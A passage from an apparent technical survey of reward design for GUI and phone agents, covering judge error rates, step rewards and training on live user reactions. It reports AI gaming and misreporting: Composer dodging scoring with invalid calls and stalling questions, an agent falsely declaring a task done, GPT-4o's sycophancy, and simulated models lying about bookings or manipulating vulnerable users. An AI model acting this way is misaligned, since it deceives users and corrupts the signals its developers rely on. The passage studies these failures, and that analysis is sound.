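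Alibaba's AutoJudge labels attempts on physical phones. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* reports that it agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of 666 attempts, and that experts who reviewed the disagreements sided with AutoJudge more often than with the annotators. The experts reviewed only disagreements, so they couldn't find attempts that both had labelled wrongly. AutoJudge accepted 473 attempts with a clear human label, and 455 of them (96%) were successes. The other 18 were among the 195 attempts that humans had not passed, a false positive rate of 9.2%. AutoJudge's precision was high because 71% of all attempts had succeeded.

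The next table applies the same calculation to several judges, assuming that their error rates stay the same when only 20% of attempts succeed. The table doesn't rank the judges, because their error rates come from different tests.

| Judge | Successes recognised | Failures accepted | Real successes among rewarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge with o4-mini, Rosset and colleagues' second set | 88% | 40% | 35% |
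| Best single judge in *CUARewardBench* | 77% | 17% | 54% |
| Three unanimous judges in *CUARewardBench* | 57% | 7% | 68% |
| Universal Verifier, second set | 69% | 8% | 68% |
| AutoJudge | 97% | 9% | 72% |
| Xiong and colleagues' rubrics with Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 7% | 75% |
| Universal Verifier, first set | 68% | 1% | 94% |

The Universal Verifier's second set is a real example close to this situation. The reported rates imply that only about 18 of its 106 attempts succeeded. The verifier accepted roughly 12 of those successes along with seven failures, so more than a third of the attempts it accepted had failed.

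Group-based training amplifies these errors. Suppose an agent can't yet do a task at all and makes 16 attempts. A judge that accepts 10% of failures, independently of one another, accepts at least one attempt in 81% of such groups. If the judge accepts only 2% of failures, this falls to 28%. When it accepts exactly one, that failed attempt gets the same +3.87 advantage as a real success would if the other 15 attempts failed. The task would also look learnable, so a curriculum could keep selecting it.

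The harm from a judge's errors depends on which failures it accepts. If it accepts them at random, a real success still earns 0.9 on average and a failure 0.1, so training becomes noisier but usually moves in the right direction. If it consistently accepts one kind of failure, such as tapping "add to cart" without choosing a size, every mistaken reward pushes the agent towards that behaviour. The nine failures that all three judges accepted in *CUARewardBench* suggest that errors are at least partly systematic.

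On easy tasks, rejected successes become the bigger problem. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and the judge has the Universal Verifier's error rates from the second set, about 86% of the attempts it rejects are successes. A strict judge suits tasks the agent rarely completes, and a more lenient one those it nearly always completes.

### Judges for demonstrations, code for reinforcement learning

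Alibaba uses a model judge for demonstrations and code verifiers for online reinforcement learning mainly because of cost, but the arithmetic also supports this choice.

Demonstrations can come from a strong agent attempting tasks that it usually completes. Xiaomi, for example, collects many of its demonstrations with a leading closed-source agent because it has to discard fewer failed attempts. If 70% of attempts succeed, a judge that accepts 10% of the failures still produces a set in which 95% of the attempts are real successes. The developer can also inspect that set before training on it.

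Reinforcement learning concentrates on tasks that the agent often fails, where the same judge has much lower precision. The agent also changes during training, so if it comes across a kind of failure that the judge accepts, the reward makes that failure more common, while a mistaken demonstration stays a single bad example. A code verifier can also accept some kinds of failure, but it can check the database for things that don't appear on the screen.

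However, this division of labour is only possible where code can check the result. On physical phones, where Alibaba also does reinforcement learning, developers usually have to rely on a judge or on rules that read the screen. Alibaba found that judge-selected steps worked at least as well as verified demonstrations, but that doesn't show whether a judge would be good enough for reinforcement learning. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, an agent improved with a judge's rewards alone. However, it made only two passes over the training tasks, which gave it little time to find and exploit the judge's mistakes.

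A developer who has to use a judge can remove many of the false rewards by checking the accepted attempts a second time, either by opening the cart or by asking a person. If 5% of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, it accepts only 14% of all attempts, and about two thirds of those are failures. Rechecking only the accepted attempts takes about a seventh of the work of checking every attempt.

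## Scoring individual steps

Suppose an agent spends 40 steps comparing kettles in several shopping apps, then puts the wrong one in the cart because it tapped the wrong listing at step 27. The attempt scores 0, and training discourages all 40 actions equally. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions were responsible for a result. Xiaomi's training on whole tasks does not solve this problem, because it gives each turn the advantage of its whole trajectory (*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*).

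A developer can assign step rewards by comparing each action with a recorded one, or by waiting until the consequences are visible and having a model judge whether the action helped.

### Comparing an action with a recorded one

To score a step by comparison, the developer takes it from a recorded attempt and gives the model the same request, history and screen. The model proposes an action several times, and a program checks whether each proposal has the right type (a tap, a swipe, typed text) and the right target or text. This is fast because nothing runs on a phone. Xiaomi does this for about 400,000 recorded steps, with 16 responses to each, before it trains on whole tasks.

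A reward for matching the recorded action can penalise valid alternatives, because a recording contains only one route. Suppose the user wants a particular kettle in the cart, and the recorded action on Taobao's front page is a tap on the search field. The kettle is also among the recommendations on that page, so tapping it would be quicker. If 12 of 16 responses tap the search field and four tap the kettle, a matching reward gives each search an advantage of +0.58 and each shortcut −1.73. If only one response taps the kettle, it gets −3.87, so training discourages a valid alternative more strongly the rarer it is.

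Xiaomi's annotators record several routes to the same result, but this helps only if the reward accepts any of them.

### Xiaomi's checks in a fixed order

*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes a step reward that uses a "cascade", a series of checks that run in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. The aim is for both the written reasoning and the action in a response to be right.

| Check, in order | Checked by | Reward if it fails |
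|---|---|---|
| Software can parse and execute the response | Rules | −1.0 |
| The action is valid and consistent with the recorded supervision | Rules | −0.5 |
| The required parts of the reasoning are present and in order | Rules | −0.5 |
| Memory, reflection and plan fit the screen, the history and the goal | Language model | −0.5 |
| The reasoning, the described action and the actual command agree | Language model | −0.5 |

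A response that passes every check gets 1.0.

Xiaomi uses a cascade rather than a weighted sum of separate scores for each quality, because the scores are hard to put on a common scale and training is sensitive to the weights. A weighted sum could also let good reasoning make up for a wrong tap, which the cascade prevents. The cascade needs less compute too, since the language model only evaluates responses that have passed the rules.

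The drawback is that very different failures get the same score. A correct tap with a missing memory note and a tap that buys the wrong kettle both get −0.5. The order of the checks also works against the kettle shortcut, which fails the comparison with the recorded action before the language model can assess it. The model might have rated the shortcut as sensible.

### Alibaba's weighted sum

Alibaba uses a weighted sum for a similar stage of training, on steps selected to cover mistakes that its model keeps making. With its terms rearranged, the formula in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* for the reward of a single action is

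$$r = F\,\big[\,C\,(w_{\text{type}} + w_{\text{arg}}\,Q) - \lambda_{\text{rep}}\,L - \lambda_{\text{sens}}\,S\,\big]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *F* is 1 if the response has a valid format and 0 otherwise.
- *C* measures whether the action has the right type.
- *Q* measures the quality of the action's details, for example how many pixels a tap is from the target or how similar the typed text is to the correct text. It is multiplied by *C*, so the details earn nothing if the type is wrong.
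- *S* marks an incorrect sensitive action, such as an unwanted purchase.
- *L* marks a repetition of earlier actions.
- The *w*'s and λ's set how much each part counts.

Suppose the correct action is a tap on "Add to cart". With invented weights of 0.4 for the type, 0.6 for the details, 1.0 for sensitive errors and 0.3 for repetition, the scores are:

| Response | *F* | *C* | *Q* | *S* | *L* | Reward |
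|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taps "Add to cart", slightly off centre | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Repeats an earlier tap that did nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Taps "Buy now", the button next to it | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Malformed response | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0 |

Tapping "Buy now" earns 0.70 before the penalty because it is the right type of action and close to the right place. The penalty for sensitive errors has to outweigh that. If its weight were 0.5 instead of 1.0, "Buy now" would score 0.20 and rank above the harmless repeated tap, which illustrates Xiaomi's concern about weights.

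The table also shows a flaw in the formula. A malformed response always scores 0, so it outscores a well-formed but wrong sensitive action whenever the penalty makes that action's score negative. If training compared a group of eight responses, seven that tapped "Buy now" and one that was malformed, the malformed response would get an advantage of +2.65. Doing nothing is better for the user than making an unwanted purchase, but training shouldn't teach the agent to produce malformed responses near a payment button. Xiaomi's ordering avoids this by giving unparseable responses the lowest score, and a developer could adjust Alibaba's formula to do the same.

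Alibaba also found that its model's choices became less varied and its reasoning shorter during this stage. It therefore rewarded variety and set a minimum and maximum length for the reasoning.

*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* points out that an action can look reasonable on the current screen but lead to a page from which the task is hard to finish. Both companies therefore follow step-level training with training on whole tasks, using outcome rewards.

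### Judging steps after the attempt

A model that scores steps after they happen, often called a process reward model, can use more evidence than a check against a recording because it can take each step's consequences into account. It can also accept a route that nobody recorded.

*StainFlow* (Hao, Hao et al., 2026) bases the score on the items a request refers to, which for the Taobao task might be the app, the kettle and the cart entry. A vision-language model looks for each item in every screenshot. If it finds the item, the item's level becomes the model's confidence. If it doesn't, the level falls by half, or by a fifth for lasting items such as the app. The average level, weighted by importance, is *p*.

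Steps where a level is high or changes become candidates for key steps. The model gathers related screenshots from the whole attempt and decides whether the candidate established something new that matters for the task. If so, *k* is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The step reward is

$$\hat r_t = 0.4\,p_t + 0.6\,k_t$$

Here is an invented attempt with equal importance for all three items and a confidence of 0.95 whenever one is visible:

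| Step | App | Kettle | Cart entry | *p* | *k* | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens Taobao | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Searches and gets the kettle in the results | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Opens an advert | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Later adds the kettle to the cart | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.98 |

On phones and desktop computers, the related screenshots usually spanned more than ten steps, so a judge that examined only the screens just before and after an action would miss much of this evidence.

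Hao and colleagues keep the outcome reward and add the step reward to it. Each action's advantage becomes

$$A_t = \frac{R-\mu_R}{\sigma_R} + 0.5\,\frac{\hat r_t-\mu_P}{\sigma_P}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, taken over attempts for the outcome reward *R* and over all steps in those attempts for the step reward. In the earlier example with two successes in eight attempts, every action in a failed attempt had an advantage of −0.58. With this formula, a good search that scores one standard deviation above the average step gets −0.08, while a bad tap one standard deviation below gets −1.08. If all eight attempts fail, the outcome part is zero, but the good search still gets +0.5 and the bad tap −0.5. A group that was useless for training now provides a signal.

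*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu et al., 2026) combines the two rewards in the same way but calculates the step reward differently. A model divides the attempt into groups of consecutive steps with a common subgoal, based on what the agent wrote at each step. The model then labels each action for whether it worked and whether it helped the subgoal, and a fixed table turns the two labels into a score. An action that worked gets 1.0 if it was decisive, 0.8 if it was useful and efficient, 0.2 if it was redundant and 0 if it was harmful. The model scores each group in the same way, then revises the group scores after assessing the whole attempt.

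The step reward is the action's score times its group's score. A useful, efficient tap (0.8) in a group that turned out to be redundant (0.2) gets 0.16. In one failed attempt, an agent was supposed to turn on Chrome's "Do Not Track" setting but never found it. The judge still scored opening the settings and the privacy page as useful, but gave 0 to the agent's false claim that it had finished.

### Feedback on the words in a response

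A score alone doesn't show what the agent should have done instead. *ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a model called the analyser to write short advice after each action, along with a score. The analyser compares the screens before and after the action, and advises on what to do in the situation the agent faced before acting.

The agent's model then recalculates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) in its original response would have been if it had received this advice. The advice supports tokens that become more likely and counts against those that become less likely. These changes give each token its own training signal, in addition to the outcome reward.

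The shifts in token probability are unreliable on their own. Du and colleagues found that the advice lowered the probability of more than 80% of tokens even in correct steps, so they give a token more weight when its shift agrees with the step's score. For a step with a score of 1, a token whose log-probability rises by 0.5 gets a weight of 0.92, while one whose log-probability falls by 0.5 gets 0.08.

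One task was to make an office program save automatically every three minutes. The agent trained on outcomes alone typed "3" into the time field, clicked OK and declared success, but the change hadn't taken effect. The agent trained with advice ticked the checkbox that enables the setting before changing the time.

### The gain over outcome rewards

The table gives success rates before reinforcement learning, after training on outcome rewards alone, and after adding step-level signals.

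| Method and test | Before | Outcome only | With step signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, AndroidWorld, smaller judge | 48.3% | 54.3% | 60.3% |
| Hao and colleagues, AndroidWorld, larger judge | 48.3% | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| Shang and colleagues, three OSWorld applications | 22.6% | 30.4% | 34.5% |
| Du and colleagues, OSWorld-Verified, general model | 33.8% | 37.9% | 39.8% |
| Du and colleagues, OSWorld-Verified, computer-use model | 41.3% | 43.8% | 47.9% |

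The gains range from 1.9 to 8.0 percentage points. The 3.2% improvement that Hao and colleagues advertise is a relative gain over the best competing step reward, not over outcome rewards. They also tested three other ways of scoring steps, two of them with both judges, and all five results were better than outcome rewards alone. That consistency is more persuasive than any single comparison, because AndroidWorld has only 116 tasks and a six-point gain amounts to seven more tasks completed.

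Shang and colleagues' results are averages over three runs. They also report single runs, in which outcome rewards reached 35.7% and their method 40.6%. Both scores are at least five points above the averages, a bigger difference than the method's gain.

Customers will use apps and functions that the developer never trained on, so the most encouraging result for consumer products is on tasks unlike those in training. Du and colleagues kept Chrome tasks and tasks involving several applications out of training. On these, outcome-only training lowered the general model's success rate from 23.0% to 21.6%, while their method raised it to 27.5%. On the kinds of tasks used in training, their method did slightly worse than outcome-only training (47.5% against 48.2%), so its whole advantage for the general model came from the unfamiliar tasks.

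The evidence from *ClawGUI* is weaker. Its judge model scores whether each action contributed to the task, based on the screenshots before and after the action and the list of earlier actions. *ClawGUI* adds this score to the outcome reward. The resulting agent completed 17.1% of MobileWorld tasks, compared with 14.5% for a version trained with GRPO. But the agent was also trained with a different method, GiGPO, which estimates the value of individual steps by comparing attempts that pass through the same state, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's scores.

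The AndroidWorld and OSWorld experiments also had the advantage of programs that checked the final outcome, which developers usually lack for commercial apps. On a customer's phone, models would probably score both the outcome and the steps, and the same misreading could corrupt both scores.

### When the step scores are wrong

Judging every step creates many more chances to be wrong. Shang and colleagues tested their judge on CUAStepBench, a benchmark in which people labelled every step of each attempt. For every 100 real errors, the judge found 57 and wrongly flagged about 130 correct steps. A reward from this judge still improved training.

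When steps are scored individually, the outcome reward still contributes to each action's advantage, and random mistakes in the step scores partly cancel out over many attempts. A wrong outcome verdict on a 40-step attempt shifts the advantages of all 40 actions in the same direction, while a wrong step score mostly affects one action.

As with outcome judges, systematic mistakes do more harm than random ones. Shang and colleagues examined 63 steps that their judge had scored wrongly and attributed 26 of the errors to insufficient knowledge of the application. For example, the judge scored "Insert, Comment" as the correct menu path when the task required "View, Notes". Rewarding that step trains the agent to use the wrong menu. Such errors may be more common in a shopping app that has just moved its buttons. Simple misreading can also have large effects. When a task required opening the latest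 email, the judge treated 3/1/2024 as later than 12/1/2024 and gave the wrong click full marks.

A poor step-level signal can be worse than none, as experiments by Du and colleagues show. With the general model, outcome rewards alone reached 37.9% success. Adding feedback from an analyser without special training gave 38.0%, almost no gain. Success fell to 35.0% when the advice came from a fixed source instead of the agent's actual screens. Removing the weighting by step score gave 36.6%, and making the token signal ten times stronger gave 35.6%.

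Step scores are riskiest on hard tasks, where they also seem most useful. When every attempt at a task fails, the outcome reward can't distinguish between the attempts, so what the agent learns depends entirely on the judge's step scores. The judge is also more likely to lack the necessary knowledge of the app on these tasks.

### The cost of judging every step

An outcome judge gives one verdict per attempt, although reaching it may take several model calls. Hao and colleagues' method must search every screenshot for the relevant items before verifying candidates.

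Running the judge in the background avoids much of the delay. Shang and colleagues collected 92.3 attempts per hour without step scores, 60.3 when each new attempt had to wait for the previous one to be scored, and 87.9 with scoring in the background. The judge still has to score the steps, but the computers running the tasks no longer wait for it to finish.

When scoring individual steps, Du and colleagues processed about 210 attempts per hour, compared with 370 for outcome rewards alone, but the agent learned more from each attempt. The general model matched the final result of outcome-only training with about 56% as many attempts, and the computer-use model with 22%. At the lower speed, the general model needed almost the same training time as with outcome rewards alone, and the computer-use model about 39% of the time. These figures exclude the work of setting up the analyser, for which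 a stronger model labelled 34,188 steps.

Using more computation for judging to reduce the number of attempts is more attractive on physical phones, where attempts are scarce. A developer can rent more processors to run a judge, but may not be able to get more phones and accounts or make more attempts without triggering the shops' anti-bot systems.

### Rewarding activity instead of progress

An agent can take many sensible-looking steps without completing its task. If asked to buy a kettle, it can open the right app, search for the right model, compare reviews and never add anything to the cart. If the reward adds up the step scores, a failed attempt like this can score higher than a successful one. A successful ten-step attempt averaging 0.8 per step would score 9, including 1 point for the outcome, while a failed 30-step attempt averaging 0.4 would score 12.

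Hao et al. and Shang et al. avoid this by comparing each step's score with the average instead of adding up the scores. Training then lowers the probability of actions that produce extra steps with below-average scores.

Results also depend on what the score measures. When Hao and colleagues rewarded only the visibility of relevant items, steps in failed attempts still averaged 0.62, compared with 0.85 in successful ones. An agent could earn that reward by staying on the kettle's product page. The full method also requires key steps to establish something new, which lowered the average in failed attempts to 0.41. The success rate rose from 56.0% to 60.3%, and the average attempt shortened from 20.8 to 18.6 steps.

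A wider gap between the scores of successful and failed attempts doesn't guarantee better training. In the same experiments, a version of the step reward with a gap of 0.32 led to a success rate of 56.9%, while another with a gap of 0.14 reached 57.8%. A developer therefore has to train an agent with a step reward before choosing it, because its average scores alone aren't enough to judge it.

### Step judgments without step rewards

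Xiaomi and Alibaba also use step judgments to make demonstrations. When Xiaomi's agent fails, an annotator replays the attempt, finds the first important error and supplies the right action. The annotator doesn't correct later errors, because most of them follow from the first. In the kettle example, the annotator would correct only the tap at step 27.

*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* also describes an automated version. A stronger model scores each step while the agent works. If the scores stay low for several steps in a row, the stronger model takes over briefly, gets the task back on a workable path and returns control to the agent. Unlike a recording of a flawless attempt, the resulting recording contains the mistake, an explanation of it and the steps that recovered from it.

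Alibaba's judge extracts useful parts from both successful and failed attempts. It keeps sequences of steps that advance the task or recover from an error. When the agent stops to reconsider or explore, the judge keeps only the first step of that phase. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* explains that this preserves the decision to reconsider without teaching the agent to copy any aimless steps that followed.

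## Using live users' reactions as reward

Code verifiers, model judges and step scores all substitute for the judgment of the user who made the request. Once an agent is released, its developer can also observe users directly. A live user signal is anything a user does during or after a task that the developer treats as evidence of success or failure, such as giving a thumbs-down or typing the same request again. These signals are easy to misread, but they cost little to collect and come from the person who knows what the request meant, such as which coffee "the same as last time" refers to.

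### What each reaction can and can't show

Suppose someone asks the agent to order a kettle. The customer might react in any of these ways:

| Reaction | What it may show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The user is pleased or annoyed | Few people rate, and they rate only what they have noticed so far |
| Cancelling the task | The agent was going wrong or was too slow | The user may have changed their mind or needed the phone |
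| User takeover | The agent was stuck or about to make a mistake | The agent may have rightly handed over a login or payment |
| Repeating or rewording the request | The first attempt missed the point | The user may want a second kettle |
| Undoing the result | The agent chose the wrong kettle | The user may have found a cheaper one, and some results, such as a sent message, leave nothing to undo |
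| Later refund | The purchase was a mistake | The kettle may be faulty, and the refund may come weeks later |
| Silence | Nothing was bad enough to complain about | The user may not have looked |

vivo trains its agent to cause some takeovers. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* describes about 5,000 samples of 14 kinds of interruption, including captchas, expired logins and payment checks. They teach the agent when to hand control back to the user and when to close a page and carry on. A reward that penalised every takeover would discourage the handovers vivo wants, so a developer would at least have to record who started each takeover and on which screen.

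Silence is usually the most common reaction, and its meaning depends on the product. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives an example of training on code suggestions, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. That is reasonable when the suggestion is on the screen and accepting it takes one key press. But if an agent orders a kettle in the background and the customer doesn't react, the developer can't tell whether the customer is content or has given up on the agent.

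Several reactions together are more informative than one alone. If a user removes a kettle that the agent added to the cart and immediately asks again in more detail, the agent probably chose the wrong kettle.

Alibaba's agent already uses people's reactions to its proposals, such as rebooking a cancelled flight. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a "feedback memory" that records whether a proposal was approved, modified, rejected, ignored or completed. This memory changes the assistant's behaviour, including how much it does without asking, but not the model's weights, so one person's rejection doesn't affect anyone else's assistant.

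### Counting a million tasks

Using reactions to train the shared model is riskier, because the users who react are not a random sample. Suppose customers give the agent 1,000,000 tasks and 80% succeed. Users give a thumbs-up after 2% of the successes and a thumbs-down after 10% of the failures. The developer receives 16,000 positive and 20,000 negative responses, so the measured success rate is 44%.

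The other 964,000 users give no feedback. The measured success rate is 98% if the developer counts their silence as success and 1.6% if the developer counts it as failure.

A developer who knew both response rates could undo the bias by dividing each count by its rate. This gives 16,000/0.02 = 800,000 successes and 20,000/0.10 = 200,000 failures. But finding those rates requires knowing how some of the silent users' tasks went. If reviewers correctly labelled 1,000 tasks chosen at random, their estimate would usually be within 2.5 points of the true 80% success rate, much closer than the estimate from the 36,000 volunteered responses.

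This calculation assumes that users notice every failure. Often they don't. An agent that deletes a school meeting to make room for a dentist appointment may get a thumbs-up on Monday, and the parent finds out on Thursday. Users who haven't noticed a failure respond like satisfied users, so the numbers change as follows while true success stays at 80%:

| Failures noticed | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Measured success | After correcting for response rates |
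|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,000 | 20,000 | 44% | 80% |
| 75% | 17,000 | 15,000 | 53% | 85% |
| 50% | 18,000 | 10,000 | 64% | 90% |
| 25% | 19,000 | 5,000 | 79% | 95% |
| None | 20,000 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

When users notice a quarter of failures, the uncorrected estimate is almost exactly right only because two errors happen to cancel, so correcting for response rates makes it worse.

The same problem can reverse a comparison between two versions of the agent. Suppose the old version succeeds on 80% of tasks and users notice half of its failures. The new version succeeds on only 75%, but users notice only a quarter of its failures. If unnoticed failures count as successes, measured success rises from 90% to about 94%, so the developer releases the worse agent.

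Response bias alone harms training less than it distorts the measured success rate. If a thumbs-up scores 1, a thumbs-down −1 and silence 0, the average reward is 0.02 for a success and −0.10 for a failure the user notices, so the reward still favours success. But an unnoticed failure also averages 0.02. Hiding a failure therefore raises the expected reward by 0.12, as much as fixing it does, and hiding it may be easier.

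### Training on the users of a code editor

The best-documented training on live users comes from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example in which Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

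$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. The model therefore learns when to stay quiet, without a separate program to filter out bad suggestions. The real reward also takes into account the size of a suggestion and whether it leads to further ones.

Cursor changes the model with the policy gradient,

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,R(s,a)\big]$$

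where *s* is the state of the code, *a* is the suggestion, π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the model gave it, and *R* is the reward. The formula holds only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. In September 2025 each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

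*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it, as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

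Composer also learned to avoid being scored. At first Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts those calls as failures. Composer later learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward penalised bad code but had no penalty for writing no code. Cursor changed the reward for edits after its monitoring showed the model editing less and less.

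Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live training than in simulation, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This argument works best when failures are visible, as they often are when code doesn't run, and offers little protection against failures that users may not notice, such as the deleted school meeting.

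### What transfers from code to shopping

Cursor's threshold rule transfers easily to GUI agents. If a developer wants the agent to order a kettle only when it is at least 95% likely to be the right one, a correct order can score 0.05, a wrong one −0.95, and asking the user 0. An agent that is 90% sure then does better by asking. Composer's behaviour suggests that the same reward would make an agent ask far too many questions on a harmless task.

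A GUI agent would receive far fewer reactions than Cursor's Tab model, which handles over 400 million requests a day and whose users accept or reject every suggestion they see. If each of the roughly 2.5 million people who use Meta's Muse daily gave it one task a day and responded at the rates in the example above, Meta would receive 90,000 reactions a day. Even with Cursor's volume of data, Jackson and colleagues found the signal noisy and needed large batches to make progress.

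Delayed reactions are also a problem. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but a refund for a kettle might come after ten days. If the developer released a new model every five hours, the refund would concern a model 48 versions old. The developer could wait for refunds and train more slowly, or predict them from early reactions, but prediction would bring back the problem of unnoticed failures. Cursor expects longer tasks to produce fewer but clearer reactions, because the user will be judging a finished result.

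Experimenting on customers can also do more harm. Policy-gradient training needs the model to vary its behaviour to discover what works better. A poor variation in a code editor briefly distracts the programmer, whereas one in a shopping app may send the customer the wrong kettle. And the developer can't have the agent place the same customer's order eight times to compare the results, as it can with test accounts, so it has to compare results across different customers' requests.

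### Learning from replies

Users' written replies can also serve as reward. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a user's next message to score the agent's previous response. A judge model reads both and rates the response +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward. "That worked" counts in the response's favour, and a repeated request counts against it. If the message contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also writes a short hint. Training then makes the agent's model more likely to choose the words it would have chosen with the hint.

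The researchers tested this on OpenClaw, a personal assistant, using a language model to simulate three users. A student wanted homework without the formatting typical of AI, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm phrases. The table shows the average number of sessions each method needed before the assistant's first response met a user's preference three times in a row.

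| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

When each user had a separate model, changing the weights was no faster than storing notes about the user, though notes take up space in every prompt. Changing the weights was faster only when all three users trained the same model. These users had different tasks and compatible preferences, so the result doesn't show what would happen if their preferences conflicted.

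Wang and colleagues also trained a GUI agent. Adding step scores to the outcome reward raised the agent's result from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks it had trained on. The step scores came from changes on the screen, with no user involved.

No maker of a consumer GUI agent appears to have published an account of training its model directly on customers' reactions. Xiaomi uses production logs to find failures, but annotators or stronger models then repair them. In *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) and the survey by Hu and colleagues, "online reinforcement learning" means that the agent learns while operating apps, using the apps' responses as feedback rather than customers' reactions. Google's and Meta's product announcements don't mention using live signals, but this is weak evidence either way because the companies may well use them without disclosing it.

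Developers can also use reactions to choose between finished models. GitHub tests its most promising code-suggestion models on a small share of real requests and compares how often users accept or hide the suggestions. The models can't adapt to these reactions during training, but the developer can still choose the wrong model.

### When approval was the target

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

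Before the release, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluation and A/B test results. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

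OpenAI presented this explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the incident doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It does show that an A/B test can miss the same problem a reward misses, since both depended on what users liked at the time. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* added that no single default personality can suit all 500 million weekly users.

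A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced more extreme versions of this behaviour in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user would reward it. When only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to recognise them from details about their character and behaved well with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

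Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users were sometimes unrealistic. The models they used were also much weaker than today's. The GPT-4o incident makes the basic concern more credible, though OpenAI's account gives no evidence that GPT-4o targeted vulnerable people.

### Whether an order is harder to fake than a compliment

A user's rating depends on what they believe when they give it, and that belief often comes from the agent's own report. Agents that act can therefore still have this problem, even though whether an order exists doesn't depend on what the user has been led to believe.

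Williams and colleagues test almost exactly this in one of their simulations. A user asks an assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. When the assistant admitted the problem, users tended to give it a poor rating. Through training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

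Checking the booking would catch the false claim. A developer could count a thumbs-up only if the order exists, or wait until the ticket or kettle should have arrived. If someone makes these checks, agents that take actions have an advantage over chatbots.

The check is much less useful when the agent talks the user out of the trip, because the missing booking then looks like the result of an ordinary change of mind. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but steered users away from booking instead. Other filters worked better in some of the other simulations, but none was best in every simulation. Mixing in general safety data didn't solve the problem either. In the therapy conversations, most of the harmful behaviour remained even when safety data made up 75% of the training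 data.

An agent can also earn undeserved approval for an order it really placed. It might buy the first acceptable kettle, describe it as the best deal available and get a thumbs-up from someone who will never compare prices. Checking the order would confirm the purchase but wouldn't reveal a cheaper kettle on the next page. Acting agents are probably less likely than chatbots to earn undeserved approval when the request is precise and the user soon sees the result, but they may be just as likely to earn it when users delegate a choice because they don't want to look into it.

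### Other people on the screen

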